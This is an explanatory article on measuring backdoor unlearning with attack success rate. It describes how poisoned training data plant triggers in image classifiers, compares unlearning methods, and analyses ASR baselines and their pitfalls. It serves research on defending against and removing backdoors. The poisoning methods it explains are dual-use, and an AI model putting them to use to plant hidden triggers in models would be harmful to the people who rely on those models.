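# Attack success rate as a measure of backdoor unlearning, and its limits

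## What are backdoors and machine unlearning, and why is one used to test the other?

A backdoor makes a machine-learning model produce a particular output, chosen by an attacker or tester, whenever the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a phrase or a style of writing. The model learns this association during training and still works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model, preferably without retraining it from scratch.

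Research on backdoors and research on unlearning both use the attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the planted answer. Researchers measure it before and after unlearning and treat a large fall as a good result. Whether they take the fall as evidence of safety or of forgetting depends on who planted the backdoor and why.

### How poisoned data create a backdoor

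An attacker copies an image of a handwritten 4, brightens a few pixels in the bottom right corner and labels the copy 9. The attacker does the same with a random portion of the training images and mixes the copies in with the untouched originals. The copies are the poisoned data, the bright patch is the trigger, and 9 is the target label.

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors in predicting the labels. For the originals, the shape of the digit is enough to predict the label. The copies are also shaped like a 4 but are labeled 9, and only the patch distinguishes them from the originals. The model can therefore reduce its error further by learning a rule about the patch. After training, it classifies a plain 4 as a 4 and a patched 4 as a 9.

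Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, ran this experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, they tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target label. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the backdoor, and the network failed to assign the target label to at most 0.09% of triggered images. In another attack, the planted label was the next digit up, so a triggered 4 was meant to be classified as a 5. The network gave the planted label to more than 99% of triggered images, while its error on clean ones stayed at about 0.5%.

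An owner who checks such a model on held-out images will find nothing wrong, because those images have no patch. The same holds outside the toy setting. Gu and colleagues trained a detector of American road signs that classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

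Further training on clean data did not fully remove the backdoor either. A similar detector, with its final layers retrained on clean Swedish signs, classified 74.9% of clean Swedish images correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. The experiment left the earlier layers unchanged, so it is a weak test of fine-tuning in general.

### What machine unlearning is meant to achieve

Most work on unlearning began with privacy law rather than attacks. Under rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on that data may still carry traces of it. The data whose influence must be removed is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retained data. In the example, the forget set could be the patched 4s.

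*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, gives the usual formal definition of unlearning. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the full dataset, $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ the retained data. Training involves chance, so $A(D)$ is a distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning turns a model drawn from $A(D)$ into one that follows the distribution $A(D_r)$, as if it had been trained without the forget set. Approximate unlearning requires only that the model's weights or behaviour be close to what training on $D_r$ alone would produce.

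Unlearning methods are therefore compared against the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone. Retraining is exact by construction but takes a lot of compute. Another exact method takes less compute by splitting the data into shards and training a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one sub-model, but the operator has to set training up this way from the start. Approximate methods start from the finished model instead, and most belong to a few families.

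- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Training moves the weights so that the loss, a measure of error, goes down; gradient ascent moves them so that the loss on the forget set goes up. The usual loss has no ceiling, so a method that simply continues will wreck the model. Practical versions limit the movement and repair the model afterwards.
- Fine-tuning continues training on the retained data and leaves the forget set out, in the hope that its influence will fade. Nothing in this procedure pushes against the forgotten data directly.
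- Relabelling gives the forget set random or wrong labels and trains on those. The patched 4s, for instance, would get arbitrary digits in place of 9, which weakens the link between patch and 9.
- Pruning looks for the weights that carry the influence of the forget set and removes or resets them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, reset redundant weights, which they identify as the main carriers of memorised detail.
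- Influence-based methods estimate by calculation where retraining would have ended up.

The last of these has a compact formula. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_r$ for the retrained ones, then to a first approximation

$$\theta_r \approx \theta + H^{-1}\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\nabla \ell(\theta;x,y).$$

At the end of training, the loss gradients from the forget set and the retained data cancel. $\Delta$ is the forget set's contribution. Removing this contribution shifts the weights by a distance that depends on $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the retained data. Inverting $H$ in full is infeasible for a large network, so these methods approximate $H$.

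Formal guarantees for approximate unlearning mostly cover models with convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Deep networks don't have convex losses, and Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022) give this as their reason for evaluating their method by experiment in *Federated Unlearning*. Much of the field also lacks guarantees for the models it studies, so researchers need a way to measure whether unlearning worked.

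### Federated learning and the departing client

All this assumes centralised training, in which one operator holds all the data. In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals or banks, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own data and returns the new weights, and the server averages them in proportion to the size of each client's dataset. If client $i$ has $n_i$ examples and returns weights $w_i$, the new model is $\sum_i n_i w_i / \sum_i n_i$. In client unlearning, one client leaves and its entire dataset becomes the forget set. *Subspace based Federated Unlearning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) explains that methods from centralised training do not carry over easily because the server cannot see the data and because, after the first rounds, every client starts from a model that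 already contains the departing client's contribution. In Halimi and colleagues' method, the departing client runs gradient ascent on its own data while staying within a fixed distance of the average of the other clients' models. The remaining clients then train for a few more rounds to repair the damage that gradient ascent does to the model.

### Danger and forgetting

Suppose an attacker added the patched 4s, and the owner has found them and wants to remove the backdoor. ASR then measures the remaining danger. If ASR is 30% after unlearning, anyone who knows about the patch can still get the planted answer about three times in ten.

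Experiments in *MUBox* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, put 5,000 poisoned images into CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and assume that the owner has identified the poison. How well unlearning repaired the model varied a good deal with the type and setting of the attack. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove a backdoor when the attacker is one of the clients jointly training a shared model. The method subtracts the attacker's past updates from the model and then restores its performance through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

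In practice, a model's owner will seldom find all the poisoned data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They poisoned 1% of the training images by whitening 0.3% of the pixels, in the corner of each image, and relabelling the images as class zero. They then revealed between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images to each unlearning method and measured triggered accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get their true label back. Retraining without the identified images failed even when 80% of the poisoned images had been identified. The remaining poisoned images, about 0.2% of the training set, were enough to teach the new model the backdoor again.

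The proper reference is therefore a model trained without any of the manipulated data, rather than one retrained on whatever remains. An owner who has found only part of the poison cannot build that model. Goel and colleagues add that unlearning is a problem of limiting computation when the owner knows the whole forget set, but becomes a statistical problem as well when the owner knows only a sample, because the method has to infer the rest of the manipulation from a few cases.

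In their tests, one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified. It shrinks weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the other data. It also significantly reduced overall accuracy, and it failed completely when the adversary had instead swapped labels between two classes. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) built a variant that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly once the identified share drops below 80%.

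Researchers can also plant a backdoor themselves to test unlearning. Suppose a hospital wants to leave a shared model, and a researcher wants to know whether an unlearning method removes the hospital's data. Before training, the researcher marks the forget set with a harmless backdoor by adding the patch to some of the hospital's images and changing their labels to the target. The patch occurs nowhere else in the training data, so if the trained model responds to it, it learned that response from the hospital's images. The researcher then runs the unlearning method and checks whether the response persists, using ASR as a proxy for forgetting.

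To test their method, Halimi and colleagues put a 3×3 pixel pattern on 66% of one client's images in a group of five clients, and on 80% in a group of ten. On MNIST, the target label was 9. After gradient ascent and one round of repair in the five-client group, the model classified 95.3% of clean images correctly and labeled 11.38% of triggered images as 9. Retraining from scratch needed more than five rounds to do as well. Li and colleagues used the same procedure to test their own method and noted that they did not consider malicious clients.

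*How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 papers that connect unlearning with attacks on machine learning, 19 of which involve backdoors. It distinguishes between using unlearning to defend against an attack and using an attack to evaluate unlearning. Backdoors are common in both roles. The review treats verification, where a user or an auditor checks whether a provider has honoured a deletion request, as a separate category. In some verification schemes, users plant triggers in their own data and apply a statistical test to the model's answers.

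ASR is the same percentage whether it is used to judge a defence or forgetting, but a method can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, an owner could train the model on the patched 4s with their correct label, 4. ASR would fall, so the defence would succeed, but the model would not have forgotten the forget set because it would have trained on it again. The experiment with partly identified poison shows the opposite case. Retraining without the images the owner found is exact unlearning of those images, but the backdoor remains.

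### Why researchers reach for this measure

Accuracy on the forgotten images, a more obvious test, may hardly change even when unlearning is perfect, because a model that has never seen those images usually classifies them correctly too. Wei and colleagues tested a retrained model on the images of a client that had left and found that it misclassified only a small subset. The remaining clients had supplied similar images, and the model learned enough from those to classify most of the departed client's images correctly.

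Halimi and colleagues ran into this problem with a second marker, mirroring the departing client's images without changing the labels. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model classified 71.14% of mirrored test images correctly, about the same as for regular ones, so they dropped that dataset from the mirrored test. A mirrored truck still looks like a truck, so the model could recognize it from what it learned on the retained data. But it couldn't learn from that data to label a 4 as a 9 when a patch is present.

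This is why a drop in ASR is easy to see with a planted trigger. ASR typically starts near 100% and is far lower in a model that never saw the trigger. The low end can also be roughly predicted without a retrained model. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025), for example, aims for the level of random guessing, which is 10% with ten classes. This is useful because unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. In the MNIST experiment with five clients, Halimi and colleagues counted 453 megabytes of traffic for retraining to reach a clean accuracy of 98.13%, compared with 167 megabytes for their method.

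Measuring attack success rate takes only one pass over a set of triggered test images. It requires the model's answers but not its weights, and yields a single percentage. The main alternative is a membership inference attack, which is used to infer from the model's behaviour whether an example was in the training data. Some versions require the tester to train additional models first. The outcome also depends heavily on how strong the attack is, as Xue and colleagues note of unlearning methods built around such attacks.

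Somebody has to insert a backdoor trigger into the data before training begins. Researchers can do this easily in a laboratory, and users can do it if they mark their data before handing them over. But a trigger can't help check whether a model has unlearned data that nobody marked.

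## How is attack success rate computed, and what value counts as success?

To compute the attack success rate, a tester adds the trigger to inputs with known labels and counts how often the model gives the target label. The tester leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. In the earlier example with 9 as the target label, a patched 9 that the model classifies as a 9 is no evidence of a backdoor, because 9 is also the correct label.

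Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to input $x$, $\tau(x)$ the same input with the trigger added, $t$ the target label and $T$ the set of test inputs $x$ with their true labels $y$. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\left|\{(x,y)\in T : y\neq t \text{ and } f(\tau(x))=t\}\right|}{\left|\{(x,y)\in T : y\neq t\}\right|}.$$

If 9,000 test images are not 9s, and the model labels 8,910 of their patched copies as 9, ASR is 99%.

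Published definitions are often looser than this. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of federated unlearning, define ASR as successful attacks divided by attempts, which leaves open whether patching a 9 counts as an attempt. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Federated Unlearning*, describe it as the probability that the model predicts the "induced wrong class" for a malicious input. The word "wrong" suggests that target-class inputs don't count, but the definition doesn't give a denominator.

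### Choices behind the formula

The tester also has to choose which images to patch. Patching held-out images shows whether the trigger works on images the model has never seen, which is what an attacker would need. The success rate can be higher on the forget set's own patched images, because the model trained on them with the target label and may have memorised some of them individually. A rate that combines both kinds of image is hard to interpret.

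Some backdoors have more than one target. In one attack by Gu and colleagues, the target depended on the true label: it was the next digit up. The formula still works if $t$ is replaced with $t(y)$, and the tester doesn't need to exclude any images because no digit is its own target. Other backdoors are meant to work on only one class, such as 4s. The denominator then shrinks to the patched 4s, perhaps 1,000 images instead of 9,000. The rate expected without a backdoor also changes, since even a clean model is more likely to mistake a 4 for a 9 than for a 0.

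When a backdoored model has several triggers, the tester must decide whether to report the average ASR or the highest. For a defence, the highest is the relevant one. If unlearning completely removes nine of ten planted triggers but the tenth still works every time, the average ASR is 10%, yet anyone who knows the tenth trigger can still get the planted answer.

### Zero or 10%?

Researchers disagree about how low the attack success rate should go. According to Jeong and colleagues, successful unlearning reduces the rate to zero. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* aims for the level of random guessing, which is 10% with ten classes, as do Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning*. Romandini and colleagues ask for a value close to the retrained model's and below the original model's.

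The disagreement comes largely from how testers treat the target class. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each of ten classes, and a model ignores the trigger completely. It classifies 90% of each class correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels. Of the 9,000 images outside the target class, it misclassifies 900, and a ninth of those, 100 images, get the target label. ASR over these 9,000 images is 100/9,000, or about 1.1%.

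Now suppose the tester includes the 1,000 images from the target class. The model classifies 900 of them correctly, and each correct answer counts as a successful attack. The total rises to 1,000 "successes" out of 10,000, or 10%, even though the model is the same and has no backdoor.

More generally, for a model with accuracy $a$ on $K$ equally common classes and evenly spread errors,

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1-a}{K-1}, \qquad \text{inclusive rate}=\frac{1}{K},$$

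where the inclusive rate is the version that counts target-class images. The inclusive rate doesn't depend on accuracy at all. With ten classes, a perfect classifier scores 10% and so does a model that guesses at random. "Random guessing" is therefore a misleading name for this goal, since a model can reach it while classifying every triggered image correctly.

When the tester leaves out the target class, 10% is the natural rate only for a model that is guessing. For the 90% accurate model, 10% would be nine times the natural rate, because 900 images would get the target label and ordinary errors account for only 100 of them. Zero is a poor goal for the inclusive rate, because the model would have to misclassify every triggered image of the target class. For ASR proper, zero is a reasonable approximation only if the model is almost perfectly accurate.

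*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* reports that on MNIST, with 9 as the target label, the retrained models averaged an ASR of 0.11% over 20 runs and gave the true label to 99.14% of triggered images. If the remaining 0.86% were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 0.10% would fall on the target. This is close to the reported ASR, which strongly suggests that the calculation left out images of 9s, since including them would have put the retrained models near 10%. The unlearning method, which resets the weights most informative about the forget set, averaged 10.14%, almost exactly the stated goal of 10% but about 90 times the retrained models' rate.

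A reader who knows which rule a paper used can convert between the two rates. With ten equally common classes, the inclusive rate is $0.9\,\mathrm{ASR}+0.1\,h$, where $h$ is the share of triggered target-class images that the model still classifies correctly. Halimi and colleagues report 11.38% on MNIST for a model with 95.3% clean accuracy, which would correspond to an ASR of about 2% if it is an inclusive rate. If it is already an ASR, it is more than twenty times the 0.5% that evenly spread errors would produce.

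Jin and colleagues report attack success rates of 5% to 10% for their retrained models on three image collections, which they describe as approximately random guessing. The models were about 90% accurate or better on clean images. If the researchers excluded images from the target class, and the trigger itself caused few errors, then roughly half or more of the models' errors must have landed on the target label. If the task had ten to twenty equally common classes, a simpler explanation would be that they included those images.

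### The retrained model as the reference

The best reference is the retrained model's ASR, measured on the same triggered images by the same rule. If a tester includes images from the target class, the retrained model's ASR rises too, so the comparison remains meaningful. Comparing against the retrained model is also closer to the formal definition of unlearning.

Jeong and colleagues give similarity to the retrained model as the main objective of unlearning. Their goal of zero ASR fits that objective only if the retrained model never gives the target label to a triggered input. The survey by Romandini and colleagues contains a similar tension, since it adds that the unlearned and original models should generally differ as much as possible on the forgotten data. A method that maximized this difference would push ASR below the retrained model's rate. The trigger would then make the model avoid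 the target label, an effect we would not expect in a model never trained on the trigger.

A measured reference also captures effects that the simple formula misses, such as the effect of trigger size. On CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues used a 10×10-pixel patch on 32×32 images, covering almost a tenth of the picture. A patch that large can hide part of an object and cause mistakes even in a model that never trained on it. Testing a retrained model on patched images can reveal these mistakes, which don't show up in accuracy on clean images.

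Errors also may not be spread evenly. In *Certifying the Right to be Forgotten*, Jiang, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied vertical federated learning, where each party holds different features of the same examples, such as a bank and a shop with different records about the same customers. They planted a white-pixel trigger in the images to be forgotten, which were half the images in two CIFAR-10 classes, or 10% of the dataset. The table compares each model's reported ASR with the rate its clean accuracy would predict if its errors were spread evenly. FedORA is their method, ICO subtracts the forget set's estimated contribution from the weights, and CVFU changes a stored matrix of confidence values.

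| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR predicted from even errors | Reported ASR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retraining | 81.55% | 2.05% | 2.08% |
| FedORA | 81.65% | 2.04% | 1.80% |
| ICO | 80.79% | 2.13% | 2.58% |
| CVFU | 78.48% | 2.39% | 4.40% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.41% | 3.51% | 3.89% |

Gradient ascent and CVFU both end with an ASR near 4%, about twice the retrained model's, but probably for different reasons. Gradient ascent damaged the model, which now misclassifies almost a third of clean images, and those errors alone would put about 3.5% of triggered images on the target label. CVFU's ASR is nearly twice what its errors would produce, so a remnant of the backdoor is a more likely explanation. Interpreting a gap from the retrained model's ASR therefore also requires looking at clean accuracy.

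However, the prediction is only a rough guide. When Jiang and colleagues added noise to one party's images, the retrained model's accuracy fell to 73.57%. If its errors were spread evenly across the wrong labels, the ASR would have been 2.94%. The reported rate was 1.61%, lower than before the noise was added, because fewer errors landed on the target label even though the model made more of them. A tester who relied on the formula would have set the reference at almost twice the reported rate.

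Models used in research are small, so the time needed for retraining is a weak reason not to use a retrained model. In *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, retraining on CIFAR-10 took 651 seconds, compared with 191 seconds for the unlearning method. At 651 seconds each, twenty retrained models would take less than four hours.

This objection is serious for a deployed model that took weeks to train. Without retraining, the operator can instead run the same images through the unlearned model without the trigger and count how often it mistakenly gives them the target label. This comparison accounts for the model's accuracy and pattern of errors, but not for the parts of the image that the patch hides. Testing with an unrelated patch of the same size would give some idea of that effect. The comparison also works after a real attack in which the operator has found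 only some of the poisoned data, whereas a retrained model would learn the backdoor again from the rest.

Even with a good reference, the way a paper summarises the comparison can hide a large difference. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* defines a normalised forgetting score for other measures, such as accuracy on the forget set:

$$\frac{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{unlearned}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

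A score of 1 means the unlearned model matches the retrained one on measure $m$. For that paper's ASR results, the score would be $(99.99-10.14)/(99.99-0.11)$, or 0.90. This suggests nearly complete success, even though the unlearned model's ASR is still about 90 times the retrained model's. Because ASR starts so close to 100%, any final value below 10% gets a score of about 0.9 or more. It is better to print the two rates side by side, or to plot the gap between them in percentage points, as Jin and colleagues do.

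### Sampling error and differences between runs

An ASR of 0% means only that the trigger never worked in the trials the tester ran. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 trials, $p_{\max}$ is about 1%. For 9,000 trials it is about 0.03%.

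The 90% accurate model from the ten-class example has a natural ASR of 1.1%, so it would show no successes in roughly a third of tests with 100 images. A score of zero on a small test is therefore compatible with the natural rate and with rates somewhat above it. It can't show that a method is better than one that scored 0.5%.

Jiang and colleagues report an ASR of 0% after unlearning a single training image and treat this, along with other measures, as confirmation that they completely removed the image's influence. They don't say how many triggered images they tested, so we can't calculate an upper limit on the true ASR. More fundamentally, one triggered image among tens of thousands may never have taught the model the backdoor, in which case ASR was already at its natural level before unlearning. Measuring ASR before unlearning would show whether this was the case.

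For rates above zero, the usual standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With a true rate of 1.1% and 9,000 trials, about 95% of tests would give a result within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate. With 300 trials, the standard error is 0.6 points, more than half the true rate.

ASR also varies between training runs, and adding test images doesn't reduce that variation. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two models trained in the same way can respond differently to the same trigger. In the MNIST experiment above, the unlearned models' mean ASR was 10.14%, with a standard deviation of 10.35 percentage points over the 20 runs. The test set held roughly 19,000 images that were not 9s. If the researchers used all of them, sampling error in a single run was only about 0.2 points, so nearly all the spread came from differences between runs. Since a rate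 can't fall below zero, a standard deviation that large means at least one run ended above 20%, and someone who ran the method only once could have reported either a clear success or a clear failure.

The retrained models varied much less, with a mean ASR of 0.11% and a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points. Compared with them, an unlearned model with an ASR of 0.2% would be unremarkable and one with 1% would be far outside the range, though many papers would describe both as close to zero. A useful result therefore includes the mean and spread over several random seeds for both retrained and unlearned models, and the number of triggered inputs in each test.

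### Several names for one rate, and one name for two

Jin and colleagues call ASR the backdoor success rate (BSR), and Romandini and colleagues abbreviate the success rate of backdoor attacks as BASR. Both terms refer to the share of triggered inputs that get the planted label, so a reader can treat them as ASR after checking which inputs the denominator includes. Label flip rate usually excludes inputs that already have the target label, because they can't flip to it. But the term can also be read as any change of label, so it needs a definition too.

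The term "backdoor accuracy" is easier to misread because papers give it opposite meanings. In *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, it means the share of triggered images that the model assigns their true label, which is triggered accuracy. Other papers use it for the share assigned the target label. A backdoor accuracy of 99% after unlearning is an excellent result under the first definition, but under the second it means the backdoor is still intact.

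The term "attack success rate" is ambiguous because researchers also use it for membership inference attacks. The survey by Jeong and colleagues lists 15 papers that report the rate for backdoors and 10 that report it for membership inference, with five papers in both lists. The survey gives zero as the goal for both kinds of attack, but zero can't be the right goal for membership inference if success means a correct guess.

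A balanced membership test uses equal numbers of examples that were and were not in the training data. An attacker who learns nothing from the model will be right about half the time, so the ideal success rate is about 50%. A rate of zero would reveal as much about the training data as 100%, because the attacker could get every answer right by reversing the guesses. The 50% figure also depends on the balance. If nine in ten test examples were in the training data, an attacker could score 90% by always answering yes.

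Jiang and colleagues avoid the confusion by reporting the two rates under separate names, MIA-ASR for membership inference and BD-ASR for the backdoor. Their retrained CIFAR-10 model had an MIA-ASR of 52.16% and a BD-ASR of 2.08%, and both are good results. A reader who mistook the 52.16% for a backdoor rate would conclude that the trigger still worked about half the time. When they removed the part of FedORA's loss that makes the model forget, MIA-ASR was 84.48% and BD-ASR was 98.55%.

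The retrained model is a better reference than a fixed number here as well. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Jiang and colleagues found a membership inference rate of around 60% for every method, including retraining. The retrained model was trained without the forget set, so an unlearned model with the same rate shows no more trace of that set than the retrained model does.

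Romandini and colleagues describe a membership inference backdoor, in which data owners mark their own examples with a trigger, as in the verification schemes mentioned earlier. Despite its name, this method measures a backdoor success rate, and the baseline is the low ASR of a model that never saw the marked examples.

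## How far does unlearning lower attack success rate in centralised training?

When one operator holds all the data and knows which images are poisoned, most unlearning methods reduce ASR to a low level and leave clean accuracy largely intact. The results are much less reliable when the operator has only a little clean data or has identified only some of the poisoned images.

### When the operator has found all the poison

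The broadest comparison is *MUBox*, which covers 23 methods. Its model, a common 18-layer image network called ResNet-18, correctly classifies 93.24% of CIFAR-10 test images before any poisoning. For the backdoor test, the researchers put a 4×4-pixel patch in the bottom right corner of 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and relabeled them as class 0. They gave each unlearning method the full list of poisoned images.

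The retrained model had a reported ASR of about 10%. This is the inclusive rate from the previous section, which counts test images that really belong to class 0, so 10% means the model has no backdoor. Most of the other methods also reached a low rate with high clean accuracy, but five did not.

One of the five, L-CODEC, updates a selected subset of weights for each forgotten image. It broke the model, which then classified almost every image as class 0, whether or not the patch was present. Clean accuracy fell to 10% and ASR was close to 100%. FCS, an entry in a 2023 unlearning competition, kept clean accuracy high but left a reported ASR of 35%. Its true ASR, excluding the class 0 images, would be about 29%. Three other entries from the same competition, MSG, CT and NIU, also left a high ASR.

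The ranking changed under a label-flipping attack, which uses no trigger. The researchers swapped labels between pairs of classes, so that some images of class 0 were labelled as class 9 and vice versa, then measured how often the model still gave the false labels after unlearning. With 2,500 flipped images, FCS and NIU were among the most effective methods. PGU and two influence-based methods, which had removed the backdoor, left most of the false labels in place. With 5,000 flipped images, the influence-based methods worked, but two methods that shift the boundaries between classes removed almost none of the false labels.

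Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*. They sort corrupted data by regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Poisoned images with the same patch and the same label are highly regular, so the model can learn one rule for all of them and may store most of it in a few weights. Images with random wrong labels share no pattern, so the model has to memorise them one by one, which involves many more weights. A method that targets a few decisive weights will therefore do well on a patch and badly on random labels. Swaps between two classes fall in between.

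This doesn't explain why FCS failed on the patch, which ought to be the easier case for many methods. A lack of tuning may be part of the reason, because *MUBox* ran every method with the settings from that method's original paper. Those settings were chosen for other tasks, and adjusting them might give better results.

The comparison also shows that success at removing a backdoor is weak evidence of success at other kinds of forgetting. One of the influence-based methods removed the backdoor with 5,000 poisoned images. When the same method had to forget all 5,000 images of one class, the resulting model still classified 100% of them correctly, whereas the retrained model got none right.

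### Removing a backdoor with a little clean data

Someone who downloads a trained model usually doesn't have a list of poisoned images and may not have the training data, but they may have some clean test images. Fine-tuning the model on those leaves the backdoor in place, because a backdoored model already classifies clean images well. Its loss on them is small, so training hardly changes the weights.

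*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gets around this with a method called SEAM. SEAM first trains the model on clean images with random wrong labels, which it redraws in every pass through the data. The wrong labels make the loss large, so the weights change a lot, especially near the output. This stage ends when accuracy on the same images falls below a threshold (20% for a task with ten classes). By then the model has lost much of its ability to do the ordinary task and much of its response to the trigger. SEAM then trains it on clean images with their correct labels. This restores the ordinary task without teaching the backdoor again, because none of these images carries the trigger.

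On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, SEAM needed clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set for forgetting and 10% for recovery (50 and 5,000 images for CIFAR-10). In a harder comparison with only 0.1% of the data, methods were scored by clean accuracy minus ASR. SEAM reached about 90% in under a minute, which means its ASR was at most about 10%. Earlier methods took around an hour to reach between 50% and just over 70%.

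Zhu and colleagues also argue for random labels mathematically. Approximating the network by a function that is linear in its weights, they show that random labels cause the most forgetting of an unknown backdoor for a fixed set of clean images. The proof applies to the approximation, and it is uncertain how closely a real network follows it when the weights move far, as they do here. The method also requires clean images that resemble those the model was trained for and that the attacker can't tamper with.

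*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* (Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) edits the weights directly instead. If the operator knows the trigger, they add it to some clean images, run these through the model and record the average activations, which are the values each layer passes to the next. The method flips the sign of these averages, rescales them to have a mean of 1, and multiplies the weights in the later half of the network by the result, which shrinks the weights linked to strong activations. If the operator doesn't know the trigger, the method uses the clean images unchanged.

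Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 with a white patch on 5% of the training images and "bird" as the target label. The poisoned model had an ASR of 94.53% and a clean accuracy of 70.5%. That accuracy is low compared with *MUBox*, which trained the same type of network to above 93% on the same dataset. The table compares retraining on clean data with some of the methods they tested.

| Method | Clean images used | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on birds |
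|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retraining | 47,500 | 4.03% | 70.27% | 60.55% |
| Activation matching | 5,000 | 5.28% | 69.64% | 58.10% |
| Activation matching | 500 | 87.17% | 69.41% | 61.47% |
| Gradient ascent | 500 | 3.81% | 59.45% | 32.98% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5,000 | 6.00% | 52.57% | 33.86% |
| Activation-guided editing, no repair | 50 | 0.00% | 65.29% | 0.00% |

Activation matching trains the model to respond to a patched image as it does to the clean original. With 5,000 images it comes close to the retrained model on every measure, but with 500 it barely works. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning also bring ASR near the retrained model's rate, but they lower clean accuracy by more than ten points.

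Activation-guided editing gives the lowest ASR in the table, lower even than retraining, because the edited model almost never labels any image "bird", with or without the trigger. It also misclassifies every clean image of a bird. Hsieh and colleagues also report a combined score, which multiplies the relative fall in ASR by clean accuracy relative to the retrained model. Editing scores 92.4 and activation matching 92.95, almost the same. Birds are only a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them lowers overall accuracy by about five points and barely changes the score.

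### Why repair can bring the backdoor back

Hsieh and colleagues noticed that the edited model no longer recognised the target class, so they added an optional repair step that briefly fine-tunes it. In most of their CIFAR-10 tests, this taught the model to recognise birds again. It also raised ASR, by amounts ranging from a few points to almost the full strength of the original backdoor.

| Network | Trigger known? | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | Accuracy on birds after repair |
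|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.00% | 9.79% | 42.07% |
| ResNet-18 | No | 0.30% | 23.09% | 55.02% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 0.00% | 4.36% | 65.50% |
| VGG16 | No | 0.00% | 92.17% | 57.83% |
| MobileNetV3 | Yes | 0.00% | 26.28% | 49.18% |
| MobileNetV3 | No | 6.09% | 84.69% | 46.51% |

A simplified example shows how this can happen. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Let $m$ be the score for "bird" minus the highest other score, so the classifier outputs "bird" when $m$ is above zero. Suppose $m$ is 6 for a typical bird and −6 for a typical cat, and the patch adds 15 to $m$. A patched cat then has $m=9$, so the classifier labels it "bird".

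Now suppose the edit subtracts 20 from the bird score of every image. The patched cat's bird score drops to −11, so ASR is zero. A real bird's score drops to −14, so accuracy on birds is zero too. To recognise birds again, the repair step must add back more than 14 points. That lifts the patched cat's score above 3, and the backdoor works again, even if the repair data contain no triggered image.

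The outcome is different if the edit also weakens the effect of the patch itself, say from 15 points to 2. A patched cat then stays below zero even after the repair has added back all 20 points. In general, if $m_t$ and $m_o$ are the original values for target images and other images, and $p$ is what the patch still adds after editing, the backdoor returns whenever

$$p \geq m_t-m_o.$$

If the ASR is zero before repair, the edit may have removed the effect of the patch or only suppressed the target label, and the ASR alone doesn't show which.

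When the operator knows the trigger, the repair data include patched images as well as clean ones, so training can directly counter the effect of the patch. Otherwise, the repair data are all clean, and nothing in them penalises the response to the patch. The results fit this account fairly well. ASR rose more without knowledge of the trigger for all three networks, and for VGG16 it rose back to 92.17%, compared with 96.25% before any editing.

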